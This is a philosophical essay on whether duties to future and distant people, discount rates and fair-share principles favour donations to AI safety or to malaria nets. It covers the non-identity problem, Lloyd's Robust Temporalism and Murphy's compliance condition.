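In Mogensen's main example, Hiroko can conceive now and have a child who will be blind, or wait a year and have a different child who will see. Rhys Southan's *Summary* of the paper uses a simpler choice between a mildly happy child, a different child who would be gloriously happy, and no child. Hiroko would be equally content with any of them. Surely she may choose the mildly happy child over no child, and no child over the gloriously happy one. It is then hard to see why she may not choose the mildly happy child over the gloriously happy one, even though the second outcome would be better.

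Mogensen does not regard this as a proof, because permissions do not always carry over either. I may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a stranger at great risk to myself. I may play video games rather than take that risk, but I may not play video games rather than keep my promise. The chance to save the stranger gives me a strong permitting reason to miss lunch but only a weak requiring reason to risk my life.

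He suggests that happy future lives give us even more one-sided reasons. On what he calls the Non-Requiring View, the good life an act would create can justify the act but never require it. This explains why a couple may have a child despite the trouble it will cause other people, and why they may decide not to. A fuller version adds that we can have a duty not to create lives full of suffering.

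Many people still feel that Hiroko must wait if she would otherwise have a blind child. Mogensen points out that we do not feel this when waiting would give her a child with sharper senses than normal. People in the far future will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so improving their world would mostly mean replacing people who are well off with others who are even better off. A duty to choose the better life is least plausible in such cases.

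Far more is at stake in the future of humanity than in one child's happiness. Mogensen replies that if Hiroko may choose the less happy child once, she may do so repeatedly, until the total loss is as large as we like. This is the weakest step in the argument, because permission to do something once is not always permission to do it every time. For example, people may turn down a particular chance to help the poor without being free to turn down every chance they get.

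If the Non-Requiring View is right, it affects aid and AI safety differently. Suppose someone has a duty to give $4,000 for malaria nets. The vast number of good lives that could follow if humanity survives might justify giving the money to AI safety instead, but could not make it wrong to buy the nets. Those lives would not excuse spending the money on a holiday. As Southan says, people who decline to work for the far future cannot "just play video games instead".

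The view also has a consequence that many people will find very hard to accept. Suppose a virus is about to make everyone infertile but will do no other damage, and one free phone call would stop it. Most people would think it wrong not to call. Mogensen could point out that billions of living people want children, or will need younger people to look after them. But if everyone alive were content to belong to the last generation, then on this view nobody would have to make the call, even if 100 trillion good lives depended on it.

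### How longtermists reply

The simplest reply is that extinction would also kill everyone alive, and they have the same claim to rescue as the child in the pond. Mogensen's argument doesn't affect this reply, since it concerns the value of future lives.

Greaves and colleagues concede that extinction "would not be so bad" on a person-affecting view, but argue that people who hold that view should still care about how AI shapes the future. Advanced AI systems might make important decisions for governments and other institutions. Since their code can be copied, they could last indefinitely. The values we give them might therefore determine how well people live for as long as there are people.

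The non-identity problem weakens this reply, because the people who would live under a well-designed AI are different from those who would live under a bad one. The reply works best if the bad AI would make people's lives worse than never existing. The fuller version of Mogensen's view would then support a duty to prevent such a future, but not a duty to turn a good future into a great one.

Other longtermists think we have strong reasons to create good lives. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley defends the total view and concludes that anyone who moves towards it should put more effort into ensuring humanity survives. The best-known objection to the total view, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, is that it implies a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, just because its total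 wellbeing is higher.

Being neutral about extra lives leads to problems too. In a handout on neutrality, Steele describes John Broome's complaint that neutrality is "greedy". Suppose two people have wellbeing levels of 3 and 4. A policy lowers them to 2 and 3 and adds a third person at 4. It harms both original people, so it seems bad. But if it doesn't matter who has which level, the result is as good as leaving the first two at 3 and 4 and adding someone at 2. On a neutral view, adding that person would make the world neither better nor worse. The same must then be true of the policy, so the extra life cancels out the harm.

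In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson argues that every view that rejects longtermism regardless of the facts has severe theoretical drawbacks, and suspects that accepting longtermism has less severe ones. But even if a longer future would be much better, we would need a further argument to show that it is wrong not to help bring it about.

### Do future people have rights now?

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that we can wrong future people now because they are "expected persons", meaning people sufficiently likely to exist. Suppose we could use some resources to protect people living 2,000 years from now from climate change, but spend them on trivial benefits for ourselves. Floris thinks we have wronged those future people even if a later generation prevents the damage. He answers the non-identity problem by arguing that we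 can owe something to future people whoever they turn out to be. In the same way, a landlord owes the next tenant a safe boiler before knowing who the tenant will be.

But Floris does not think future people's rights are as strong as ours. If two people are on a sinking boat and we can save only one, we should toss a coin, because their rights are equal. An expected person matters only because actual persons matter, and Floris infers that the living have a higher moral status for now. If the climate money could instead feed people who are hungry today, and the two needs were equally serious, we should feed the hungry. He therefore accepts that the far future is *a* key moral priority, but not that it is the most important one.

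Floris's account better supports a duty to prevent a future in which people live badly than a duty to prevent extinction. The rights he mentions include a sustainable environment and enough resources, and he does not argue that anyone has a right to be born. Strangely, his account also implies that a growing danger of extinction could weaken or remove future people's claims just when they most need our help, because they have rights only if they will probably exist.

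Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, assumes that future people can have the same kinds of complaint against us as the living. She argues that each complaint would still be very weak if we compared people one at a time, as contractualists do.

Curran tests this reasoning on living people. A volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing all ten million people in a city, and an engineering project would remove the danger. The same money could save Donald, who will otherwise die of an illness. The project would save 5,000 lives in expectation, but its benefit to each resident is tiny compared with Donald's, so by this reasoning the money should go to Donald. Curran admits that governments seem obliged to deal with such risks. She replies that we have precautions against natural disasters that definitely work, and over time they will almost certainly save people, whereas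 we have no reliable way to control the far future.

That reply depends on how much control we have, not on whether the victims have been born. An AI catastrophe that could happen within a few years may therefore be more like the volcano than the far future, if some precautions against it work.

### If only the living count

Counting the eight billion people alive today instead of 100 trillion future people divides the expected benefit by 12,500. Under Greaves and colleagues' assumptions, the £10,000 gift to AI safety then saves 0.8 lives on average instead of 10,000, while the same gift to aid saves about four. The cost of saving a life through asteroid defence rises from $400 to about $5 million.

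On these figures, AI safety does 2,500 times as much good as aid if 100 trillion people are at stake, so someone who goes by expected value must still prefer it even if they think the estimate is a thousand times too high. With eight billion at stake, AI safety does a fifth as much good as aid, and a tenfold correction to the estimate could reverse the ranking. The case for AI safety then depends, like the break-even comparison, on how likely the catastrophe is, how soon it might come and how much a donation can reduce the risk.

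Counting only the living can also change which precautions are worth paying for. Suppose a shelter would let 10,000 people survive a disaster that killed everyone else, and that they could eventually rebuild civilisation. The shelter could be almost as valuable as preventing the disaster if future generations count, but it would be far less valuable if only the living do, because it would save 10,000 people rather than eight billion.

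## Whether distance in space or time weakens the duty

Someone can accept that distant strangers and future people count, and still think that the duty to rescue them weakens with distance in space or time. Malaria nets soon protect people who live far from most donors. An AI catastrophe would harm people everywhere, including the donors themselves, but nobody knows when it would happen. Distance in space and distance in time could therefore affect the two causes differently.

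### Near and far strangers

Singer wrote in 1972 that it makes no moral difference whether the person he can help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away. He argued that anyone who accepts a principle of impartiality or equality cannot discriminate against people merely because they are far away. He granted that it can be easier to see what a neighbour needs and to provide it, which would be a practical reason to look after one's own town first. But he thought fast transport and expert relief workers had largely removed that reason.

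Peter Unger argued from cases in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). In one, a driver who has lovingly restored a vintage car meets a man who will lose his badly cut leg unless someone takes him to hospital. The driver leaves him there because the blood would do more than $5,000 of damage to the leather seats. Most people condemn the driver, but they are much more lenient towards someone who throws away an appeal from Unicef, although a $100 cheque would have saved more than thirty children.

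Unger then varied the distance. If the driver hears the wounded man over a radio from miles away, it still seems wrong to ignore him. If someone on holiday in a poor country throws away an appeal for children dying nearby, this seems no worse than doing so at home. Unger concluded that distance does not explain why people judge the car and envelope cases differently. He thought they respond to how conspicuous a need is, and that this has no moral importance.

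The philosopher Frances Kamm, the best-known defender of the view that distance matters, uses a more closely matched pair of cases. A visitor to a foreign country is the only person who knows that many children are drowning in a pond, and she can save one of them by putting $500 into a machine that will scoop the child out. In one case she is walking past the pond, and in the other it is in a distant part of the country. Kamm thinks the visitor's duty is stronger when the pond is near.

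In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer compares two cases in which a bystander can use a phone app to save a stranger. The stranger is ten feet away in one case and 1,000 miles away in the other. Pummer thinks the reason to help is about as strong in both.

Two cases meant to test whether distance matters have to be alike in every other way, because nearness usually comes with other things that could matter, such as seeing the victim or being the only person who can help. If people judge saving a child from a pond differently from donating to fight malaria, any of these differences could be the reason. If only the distance changes and the verdict stays the same, distance probably makes no difference, at least in that case.

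Kamm has several possible answers. One is that although most people think the bystander must use the app in both cases, the two duties may not be equally strong. To compare them, we would have to raise the cost until one rescue became optional. Perhaps the bystander must give up $10,000 to save the stranger ten feet away but only $5,000 to save the one 1,000 miles away. Distance would then matter, but a $4,000 gift that saved a distant child would still be a duty. Distance would have to weaken the duty a great deal to excuse people from giving to aid, and no one who looks at the paired cases seems to find an effect that large.

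Kamm (2004) argues in *The new problem of distance in morality* that philosophers have defined the problem too narrowly, as a question about the distance between a helper and a stranger in need. A helper can also be near the threat or the means of stopping it. In both of Pummer's cases, the bystander is holding the phone. If being close to the means of rescue can strengthen a duty, this might hide a difference that the stranger's location would otherwise make. That is a fair objection to the design of the pair, but it does not support giving less to aid, because donors also have the means of rescue at hand, often on a phone.

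Kamm also has an explanation of why distance might matter. As the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations* puts it, what is close "looms larger" from a human perspective. Kamm thinks we may act from that perspective, but in return have strong duties to people near us. This has some appeal, since someone who may put their own life first should perhaps also deal with what happens in front of them. But something distant can loom larger than something close, as when a friend of a friend collapses on a video call from Sydney and a stranger collapses behind the wall of the next flat.

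Readers who disagree about such cases may have little more to say to each other. Violetta Igneski, reviewing *The Rules of Rescue*, observes that Pummer's explanations are of limited value to people who do not share his intuitions. We can also judge a distance-based duty by its results. The philosopher Anna Hartford considers refugees, who often make dangerous journeys to become near. If a rich country owes far more to a family at its border than to the same family in a distant camp, the family has a reason to risk drowning to reach the border.

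### Two missiles

Almost all philosophers who discuss the matter deny that distance in time weakens a duty. *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) is a rare defence of the view that it does. In Lloyd's example, a woman trapped in a military bunker can deactivate only one of two missiles. The first will kill all 5,000 people in one town in five days, and the second will kill all 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. Many people Lloyd described the case to thought the woman should stop the first missile, even though more people would die.

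Lloyd defends what he calls Robust Temporalism, the view that nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save. He measures nearness as the time between the choice and the harm. On this view, we are sometimes required, not just permitted, to save people who are in danger soon instead of a larger number later.

Lloyd begins from the fact that each of us can affect only a limited region of space and time, because nobody can change the past or send a signal faster than light. The woman in the bunker and the people of the first town have almost the same future to worry about. By the time the second missile fires, seventy years of events will be beyond anyone's influence. Lloyd suggests that sharing a moral burden in this way is a relationship, a little like friendship or common nationality, and that it creates a special obligation.

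The argument does not weaken duties to people far away in space. If two people will be in danger at the same moment, one in the next street and one abroad, both share equally with the rescuer in what is still undecided. Lloyd can therefore agree with Singer about distance in space while disagreeing about distance in time. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, also argue that concern for future wellbeing should decline with time, partly because of special duties and overlapping moral concern.

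Lloyd admits he does not yet know how to define the overlap between two people's regions. This is a serious gap, because the woman in the bunker can already affect everything that the people of the second town will be able to affect, and in that sense she shares their whole region.

The argument also applies only to people who have moral duties of their own, and Lloyd accepts that it gives no extra protection to those who lack moral agency. Malaria nets mostly save small children, and a two-year-old has no moral duties. Unless the duties a child will have later are enough, on Lloyd's argument we have no stronger duty to a toddler at risk of malaria this year than to one at risk in a century.

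### One life now or three in a century

Economists use a yearly discount rate to express how much nearness in time matters. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen (2019) describes a dispute over this rate, 𝛿, between two climate economists. William Nordhaus discounts future wellbeing by 1.5 per cent a year. Nicholas Stern rejects discounting for time itself and uses a rate of 0.1 per cent only to allow for the chance that humanity will die out before the benefits arrive.

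Suppose we can save either one person now or three people in a hundred years. If we discount future lives at 1.5 per cent a year, one life now counts as much as 4.43 lives then (1.015 to the power of 100), so we should save the one. At 0.1 per cent, one life now counts as much as only 1.11 lives then, so we should save the three.

| How far off the danger is | People who match one person now, at 0.1% | People who match one person now, at 1.5% |
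|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.005 | 1.08 |
| 20 years | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| 100 years | 1.11 | 4.43 |
| 500 years | 1.65 | 1,710 |
| 1,000 years | 2.72 | 2.9 million |

Ordinary opinion may be closer to Nordhaus's view. In a 2003 survey that Lloyd discusses, people said how many lives a programme would have to save a hundred years from now to be as good as one that saved 100 lives this year. The median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 per cent a year.

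Any constant discount rate leads to absurd results over long periods. At 1.5 per cent a year, saving one person today matters more than saving a billion people in about 1,400 years. Lloyd finds this extremely implausible, so he rejects constant rates. On his view, the duty weakens as the danger gets further off, but levels out above zero. This fits his comparison with friendship. We have stronger duties to our friends, but we still owe something to people who are not our friends, and we would owe at least that much to anyone, however late they live.

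A curve of this shape has the awkward consequence that a duty can reverse as time passes, even if no one learns anything new. Suppose the curve falls steeply for fifty years and is nearly flat after that, and a foundation must choose between saving ten people in 100 years and fifteen people in 130 years. Today a person in either group counts almost the same, so the foundation should plan to save the fifteen. A century later, the ten are in immediate danger and the fifteen still have thirty years. If a thirty-year delay halves the strength of the duty, the foundation should now save the ten.

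Lloyd replies that our obligations to people we love can change in the same way. A man married to an archaeologist is setting up a charitable foundation to support a museum of her finds. A reliable oracle tells him that she will die in a few decades and that he will then marry a cancer researcher. He therefore knows he will one day have a strong reason to move the money to cancer research. But his loyalty to his present wife still gives him a reason to write a charter that prevents the move.

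The example makes such a reversal seem less strange, but the husband's obligations change because he marries someone new, whereas the foundation's duty changes even though the same twenty-five people are in danger throughout. Such reversals would also make it hard to complete any long project of prevention, because people who planned to stop the greater disaster would keep abandoning the work for smaller dangers that had come closer.

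### What time might stand for

The usual argument against discounting for time is that lateness tends to accompany things that matter but does not itself matter. Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, notes, for example, that a later benefit is often less likely to happen and that later people may be richer. We can allow for each of these directly. If a precaution has only a one in three chance of working, we should count a third of its benefit, whether that benefit would come tomorrow or in a century.

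A thought experiment in Riedener's *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* isolates time from other factors. At midnight tonight, the whole universe will freeze for a thousand years and then carry on as if nothing had happened. It would be silly to think that we therefore have less reason to buy a present for someone whose birthday is tomorrow. Lloyd could reply that no events will take place during the freeze, so we will still share the same future with that person. But then events would matter rather than time, and nearness in time would not *always* strengthen a duty.

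Family relationships are a more familiar reason to favour people who live sooner. We may care more about our children than about strangers, and somewhat less about our grandchildren than about our children. In a 2019 talk with the same title as his paper, Mogensen calls the resulting view "discounting for kinship". This view is not open to the common objection to discounting that a person's date of birth cannot make them less deserving or lower their moral status. Mogensen, for example, cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but does not think that other people have a lower status than she does.

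But kinship can justify only a limited discount. Parfit pointed out that the discount removes only the extra concern we have for family, so our remotest descendants should never count for less than strangers alive today. Mogensen calculates that if we discount people 500 years from now at 1.5 per cent a year, we must also be willing to put one living relative ahead of 1,710 living strangers, which he calls an excessive degree of clan loyalty.

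Kinship gives an individual donor no reason to prefer a stranger now to a stranger later. A child with malaria in Togo today and one there in 2126 are equally unrelated to someone in Toronto. Mogensen thinks this may differ for humanity as a whole. Two mothers, for example, might each have a son among three drowning children and be able to save two of the three only by acting together. Neither would have a family reason to prefer the other's son to the third child, but together they would have most reason to save both sons. Similarly, everyone now alive might together have more reason to care about the next generation than about later ones.

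Riedener doubts that this is enough to answer longtermists. If each of a quadrillion future people counts as much as a living stranger, their interests still outweigh almost everything else. He therefore offers two reasons to care less about people in the far future than about living strangers.

One reason distance in time might weaken the duty is authenticity. In a million years, people may enjoy things we cannot imagine. Riedener imagines "schmusic", which listeners would experience by sensing moving magnets. Someone who works to bring about such lives cannot really appreciate what would make them good, so their concern for those lives may be somewhat inauthentic.

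The other reason concerns meaning in the helper's own life. Riedener compares a sperm donor with the woman who raises the resulting child. However happy the child turns out to be, the child's life adds more meaning to the mother's life than to the donor's, because it reflects the mother's care and values in detail. Someone who invests in AI safety today and so makes possible a marvellous life in a million years would be even less involved in that life than the donor is in the child's.

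Riedener's reasons bear less on rescue than on other kinds of help. A passer-by can save a child without understanding anything she will grow up to enjoy, and few people would put the meaning of their own lives before saving hers. But the reasons have more force when applied to lives that would never begin if humanity died out, which account for most of the far-future value in the case for AI safety. Riedener still thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now, and that the United States should invest more in AI safety.

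### When the danger is years away

If nearness in space strengthens the duty, that does little to favour AI safety over aid, even though an AI catastrophe would kill the donor's family and neighbours. Suppose a Londoner gives each of the city's nine million people ten times the weight of a distant stranger. A catastrophe that killed all eight billion people alive would then count as only about 1 per cent worse than if everyone had the same weight. Nearly all the victims would live as far from the donor as the children who need bed nets. A principle that lets people ignore most of what they could do for distant strangers would therefore weaken the case for AI safety almost as much as the case for aid.

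Having family among the potential victims matters more as a motive than as a reason for a particular gift. A parent may feel that the danger is personal, as Gowers did about his grandson. But if £10,000 lowers everyone's risk by one in ten billion, it lowers the risk to the parent's child by the same amount, so a parent who wanted only to protect that child would do far better to buy a safer car.

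If the catastrophe could come soon, its distance in time does little to separate aid from AI safety, and matters far less than doubts about how much a gift lowers the risk. In the earlier comparison, a $4,100 gift saved one life on average through aid and about 33 through AI safety, assuming that $1 billion lowers the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points. At Nordhaus's discount rate, those 33 lives count as about 30 if the catastrophe is five years away and about 24 if it is twenty years away. The two gifts would count equally only if it were more than 230 years away, and by then everyone in the comparison would have died of other causes.

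The other reasons for favouring people who live sooner are also much weaker when the danger is this close. Riedener counts anyone living in the next couple of hundred years as a contemporary, so his arguments give no reason to care less about the victims of an AI catastrophe in 2030. Kinship gives donors with children a reason to care more about those victims. Lloyd's curve has barely begun to fall by 2030.

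The remaining objection is to counting all the generations that might follow. Its strength depends on whether the discount ever levels out. Greaves and colleagues suppose that ten billion people will live in each century, or about 100 million for each year. At a constant discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year, all of these future people together count for no more than 6.7 billion people today (100 million divided by 0.015). That is fewer than the eight billion already alive, even if humanity is certain to last for ever.

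A curve that levels out above zero gives a very different result. Lloyd imagines a donor who can use $3,500 either to save one child from malaria or to add an average of 500 future lives by reducing the risk of an engineered pandemic. He argues that the donor should choose the child if the curve levels out at a value more than slightly below one in 500, which he finds reasonably plausible.

But on Greaves and colleagues' figures, a level near one in 500 would still favour AI safety over nets. They expect a £10,000 gift to AI safety to save 10,000 people, nearly all of them in the distant future. If each counts for one five-hundredth of a person today, the gift is still equivalent to saving 20 people today, against four for nets. Nets would come out ahead only if the curve fell below one in 2,500. Lloyd avoids saying that one person today matters more than a billion in the remote future, but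 he does so by giving future people enough weight that their numbers still decide the comparison.

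## Whether each person owes only a fair share

Most people who could help the distant poor, or help reduce the danger from AI, do little or nothing. If they all contributed, each person's share might be small. Some philosophers conclude that nobody owes more than that small share, however little others do. On this view, someone could give every stranger equal weight, near or far, and still have done enough after a modest gift.

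### Murphy's principle

The philosopher Liam Murphy is the best-known defender of the view that each person owes only a fair share. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argues that the real fault of utilitarianism is that it makes unfair demands on the people who obey it when others do not, rather than that it asks too much.

In practice, not everyone does what morality requires of them, so we live under partial rather than full compliance. Under Murphy's compliance condition, the demands of beneficence on one person must not grow because other people do less. DiGiovanni (2012), in *Against Collective Consequentialism*, quotes the full version, in which these demands must not exceed what they would be "under full compliance from now on".

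Keith Horton's *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011) defines a fair share as what a person would have to do if everyone contributed as they should. Murphy measures the share by how well off the helper ends up, rather than by money given or people saved. DiGiovanni breaks the calculation into three steps. The helper first imagines that everyone complies from now on, and then works out how well off the helper would be in that world. Finally, in the actual world, the helper does as much good as possible without becoming worse off than that.

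The principle rests on the idea that beneficence is a joint project. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska explain in *Partial Compliance Theory*, Murphy contrasts it with the duty not to harm, which each of us has individually. Everyone in a position to help holds the duty to help collectively, and each person owes a part of it.

### A fair share of poverty relief

Singer considered a version of this argument in 1972. If everyone in his position gave £5 to Bengal, there would be enough for the refugees, so perhaps he need not give more than £5. He replied that this would follow only if the others were giving £5. Since they were not, a larger gift would prevent more suffering. In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) identifies this as the decisive point for Singer.

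By a rough estimate, a fair share today is more than £5 but still small. About 800 million people live in extreme poverty, on less than about $3 a day. If an extra dollar a day for each of them were enough to end extreme poverty, the total cost would be $292 billion a year. If about a billion adults in rich countries can afford to pay, an equal share is $292 a year, or 80 cents a day. The person with the piano, who takes home $80,000, would give less than 0.4 per cent of it. Given to the best health charities, at $4,100 per life, that share would save one life every fourteen years.

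The person in the earlier example gave $4,000 a year, nearly fourteen times the fair share of $292. If they owe only that share, the rest of what they gave is generosity.

But $292 is each donor's yearly share of the cost of ending *extreme* poverty, and Murphy's principle has no such stopping point. If everyone did as much good as they could, they would not stop once everyone had reached $3 a day, because someone on $4 a day still needs another dollar far more than most donors do. They would continue until further giving did more harm than good. Full compliance would lower the cost to each donor, but by much less than the figure of 80 cents a day suggests, since that figure is small partly because the goal is modest.

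### Two bystanders and two children

In the standard test of Murphy's principle, two bystanders are at a pond where two children are drowning. Each bystander could easily save one child, but one bystander walks away. Most people think the other must now save both children.

In DiGiovanni's version, the first rescue ruins your shoes. If you can then save the second child without losing anything more, Murphy can agree that you must, since you end up no worse off than if the stranger had stayed to help. But suppose you are holding the first child in your right arm, and reaching for the second with your left will ruin an expensive watch. With the stranger's help, you would have lost only the shoes, so Murphy's principle lets you leave the second child to drown rather than ruin the watch.

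Horton reports that Murphy accepts this kind of verdict, but Kugelberg and Stemplowska read him as allowing that the principle may not apply to some special emergencies, though it would apply to repeated ones. The exception gives the right answer in the pond case, but it seems to imply that fairness to the rescuer matters less than the child's life. It is hard to see why that would change when such rescues become common, unless the rescuer's total burden has also become large.

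The words "from now on" cause a further difficulty. Mogensen (2019), in *What does the future ask of us?*, notes that Murphy does not apply the condition to past failures that nobody can reverse. If the stranger has driven away and cannot get back in time, his failure is of that kind, and full compliance from now on would mean that you save both children. But while he is still within shouting distance, you owe only one rescue. Whether the stranger can still get back should not determine whether you may leave the second child to drown.

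Kugelberg and Stemplowska raise a similar problem about when to calculate the shares. If ten adults reach a pond one by one, twenty seconds apart, no moment seems the right one. And if one adult quickly saves all ten children, the other nine have no one left to save, so what other people do can reduce a person's duty. If so, we need a reason why it can never increase the duty. They suggest that we could keep Murphy's idea of a joint duty but divide it again whenever someone leaves, so that if five of the ten adults go, the remaining five must save two children each.

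Singer held that a passer-by who sees a child drowning is no less obliged to go in when other people are watching and doing nothing than when alone. Pummer reaches a similar view by comparing a lone rescuer with one of many people who could save the same stranger. Other possible rescuers do matter if one of them is already in the water, because the passer-by may then have nothing left to do.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska test this another way. Suppose nine of ten adults fail to reach the pond, either because they walked off or because a fallen tree blocked their path. In both cases one adult is left with ten children, and the rescue is equally hard. If that adult must save all ten when the tree blocked the others, it is difficult to tell the tenth child that she may be left to drown when the others selfishly walked off.

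### Who should take up the slack?

Taking up the slack means doing what others should have done. David Miller's *Taking up the slack?* (2013) discusses cases in which many people can together prevent a harm and divide the work fairly. Miller thinks that the people who leave, unlike trees, are moral agents and remain responsible for their share, so justice does not transfer it to whoever stays. Kugelberg and Stemplowska add that he still recognises a humanitarian obligation to save the remaining children. They also point out that we normally help victims of crime even though the criminal is responsible.

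The distinction between justice and humanity might affect which duties others may enforce. Suppose only duties of justice permit threats like the one against the swimmer's camera in Miller's beach example. Then it would be wrong to use such a threat to make the swimmer rescue a second person in place of someone who had left, even though he would act badly by refusing.

Murphy's defenders argue that people who do their part should not suffer because others fail to do theirs. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008) replies that the people still in need should not suffer for those failures either, and that they stand to lose far more. Someone has to bear a loss when others shirk, and a ruined watch is a much smaller loss than a death.

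Finley agrees that taking up the slack is unfair but blames the shirkers rather than morality. He holds that shirkers commit two wrongs, one against the people they should have saved and one against the rescuers who have to do more. He is inclined to accept Anja Karnein's view that the unfairness counts against the shirkers, for instance when deciding how much compensation they owe, but does not reduce what the rescuers owe to the people in the water.

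Finley gives a real example from the Mediterranean. After a boat carrying about 500 migrants sank off Lampedusa in 2013, Italy began a naval rescue programme credited with saving some 200,000 people in the year it ran. Italy asked the rest of the European Union to help with the cost, and the EU replaced the programme with one that critics say put border control first. Italy had grounds to complain about its neighbours, but that would have been a poor reason to leave people in the sea while the ships were still there.

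Horton offers a compromise. He first rejects Murphy's claim that a principle cannot be unfair in the ordinary sense if it requires the same of everyone. A prison warden who promises an inmate extra rations for a month of extra work, then demands a second month, treats the inmate unfairly even if he does the same to every other prisoner. But unfairness comes in degrees. A child's life easily outweighs the unfairness of having to give up a watch, though it might not outweigh the unfairness of having to give up most of what one owns.

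This seems to me the most believable version of the fair-share view. In Pummer's terms, the unfairness would be a permitting reason that grows with the extra cost. It could strengthen a donor's case for stopping after giving $160,000, but it could not excuse someone who gives $292 a year and ignores every further chance to save a life cheaply. It also doesn't set a definite limit on what each person owes, which was much of the appeal of Murphy's principle.

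### A fair share of AI safety

Nobody knows what it would cost to make AI safe. Suppose the right budget is $20 billion a year, about eleven times the grants expected in 2026. The table divides this and other budgets equally among a billion adults. The malaria row multiplies 600,000 deaths a year by $8,000 for each death prevented. That total is surely too low, because the last deaths would cost much more to prevent than the first.

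| Goal | Assumed cost per year | Equal share per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety grants at the level expected for 2026 | $1.85 billion | $1.85 |
| Preventing deaths from malaria | $4.8 billion | about $5 |
| AI safety at the supposed budget | $20 billion | $20 |
| Ending extreme poverty | $292 billion | $292 |

Someone who earns $80,000 a year and gives a tenth of it to AI safety gives $8,000, which is 400 times the $20 share. Even if the budget should be ten times larger, their share would be $200, and they would still be giving 40 times that amount.

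Equal shares are also too high for most people if richer people should pay more. DiGiovanni assumes Murphy would agree that a billionaire owes much more than a shop worker. The stock that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away was worth $112 billion in November, enough to cover the $20 billion annual budget for more than five years. If everyone paid their fair share, a few hundred very rich people might cover everything, and ordinary donors would owe nothing.

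A person's fair share of donations might also be nothing because a few governments and companies could probably remove most of the danger without any donations. If they all did what they should, the companies would not build AI systems they could not control, and governments would agree on limits and enforce them. There would then be little for charity to do, though the public would still have to vote sensibly, pay some tax and perhaps wait longer for better AI.

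Murphy's principle implies that the more a danger depends on a few powerful people, the less everyone else owes when those people fail. Suppose a ship's crew refuses to plug a leak. If the crew had done its duty, the passengers would have had nothing to do. That does not mean a passenger with a hammer and some planks may stay in his cabin while the others drown.

The victims' claims to help are also no weaker when the danger comes from wrongdoing. In an example from Kugelberg and Stemplowska, five people have rabies because someone deliberately infected them, and five others because they happened to meet a sick dog. All ten deserve an equal chance of treatment. Likewise, people endangered by a reckless company have as strong a claim to help as people endangered by an asteroid.

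The fair-share view has a stronger argument from incentives. Finley discusses the philosopher L. J. Cohen's worry that people will be tempted to hold back if they know that someone more conscientious will do their work for them. An AI company may spend less on testing its models if charities will test them. A donor who sees this happening could pay for a campaign to make the company do its own testing. The donor would still be taking up slack, but to get the work divided more fairly rather than to do the company's share.

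Two rival companies might each say that slowing down alone would change nothing. Finley describes a case with the same structure, in which six children are drowning and three swimmers can each save two easily and three at most. One swimmer saves three, while Smith and Jones save nobody. Jones says that if he had helped, he and the first swimmer would have saved three each, so his idleness added nothing to the first swimmer's burden, and Smith can say the same. Finley answers that both contributed to the burden, just as everyone who votes for a winning candidate contributes to the victory, even if no single vote decided it. Jones's excuse also doesn't account for the three children he could have saved.

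### When half the effort is not worth half as much

So far, each extra rescue has done about as much good as the one before, but preventing a catastrophe may not work like that. Suppose the $20 billion would pay for a monitoring system that removes 90 per cent of the danger, but half of the system would remove only 10 per cent, because developers could move to places it did not cover. If half of the billion adults paid their $20, they would remove 10 per cent of the danger. If each of them then paid another $20, they would remove a further 80 per cent. Their second payment would do eight times as much good, yet Murphy's principle would let them stop after the first.

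Conversely, if hardly anyone pays, the system may never work, and a single $20 share would then achieve nothing. Murphy's third step, under which people should do as much good as they can within their limit, is sensible here. They should spend the $20 on something that works without everyone else's contribution, such as malaria nets.

A company that pauses alone may be in the same position, since its rivals could carry on and take its customers. Climate policy raises a similar question when some countries cut their emissions and others do not. *Stepping in for the Polluters?* grants that stepping in for others is unfair but denies that this is a decisive objection. It also finds no good evidence that such cuts are ineffective, and adds that if they were, countries could take up the slack in other ways. An AI company that would achieve little by pausing alone could still share its safety research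 or support rules that bind its rivals too.

### If later generations also do their part

Murphy's principle is meant to protect people from excessive demands. It may do so with poverty, because each person has less to do when more people help. But Mogensen argues that with the far future, full compliance itself makes the demands extreme.

One economic model of how much each generation should save for later ones assumes that all generations are the same size, that everyone within a generation is equally rich, and that there is a small constant chance of extinction each year. It also assumes that a 10 per cent rise in consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. On these assumptions, the best share of output to save is roughly one minus the ratio of the yearly chance of extinction to the rate of return. With a 0.1 per cent chance and a 4 per cent return, we should save about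 97 per cent of what we produce.

The rate is high because the model assumes that later generations will save too, so our sacrifice keeps earning returns for all of them. As a simpler case, suppose there is no risk of extinction before the last generation, and each generation can either spend its inherited fortune or pass some of it on. On the same assumption about consumption, the best plan divides the original fortune into equal parts, each of which grows until its generation spends it. If our children will spend everything they inherit, there are only two parts, and we may spend half. But if nine later generations will each pass on what they should, we may spend only a tenth.

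Similarly, according to Southan's *Summary* of Mogensen's paper on extinction risk, the future holds little value for us to protect if we expect later generations to let the world collapse. If humanity survives this century but faces a 10 per cent chance of extinction in every later one, it can expect to last about ten more centuries, which means 100 billion more lives at ten billion per century. If later generations all did their part and cut the risk to 0.1 per cent per century, humanity could expect about a thousand centuries and ten trillion lives, so surviving this century would be worth a hundred times as much.

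Mogensen argues that earlier generations' failure to save enough does not lower the limit on what we owe. If they had complied, we would be richer, so saving 97 per cent now might leave us worse off than we would have been under full compliance throughout history. But Mogensen replies that Murphy's condition concerns only compliance from now on, since our ancestors can no longer do their share.

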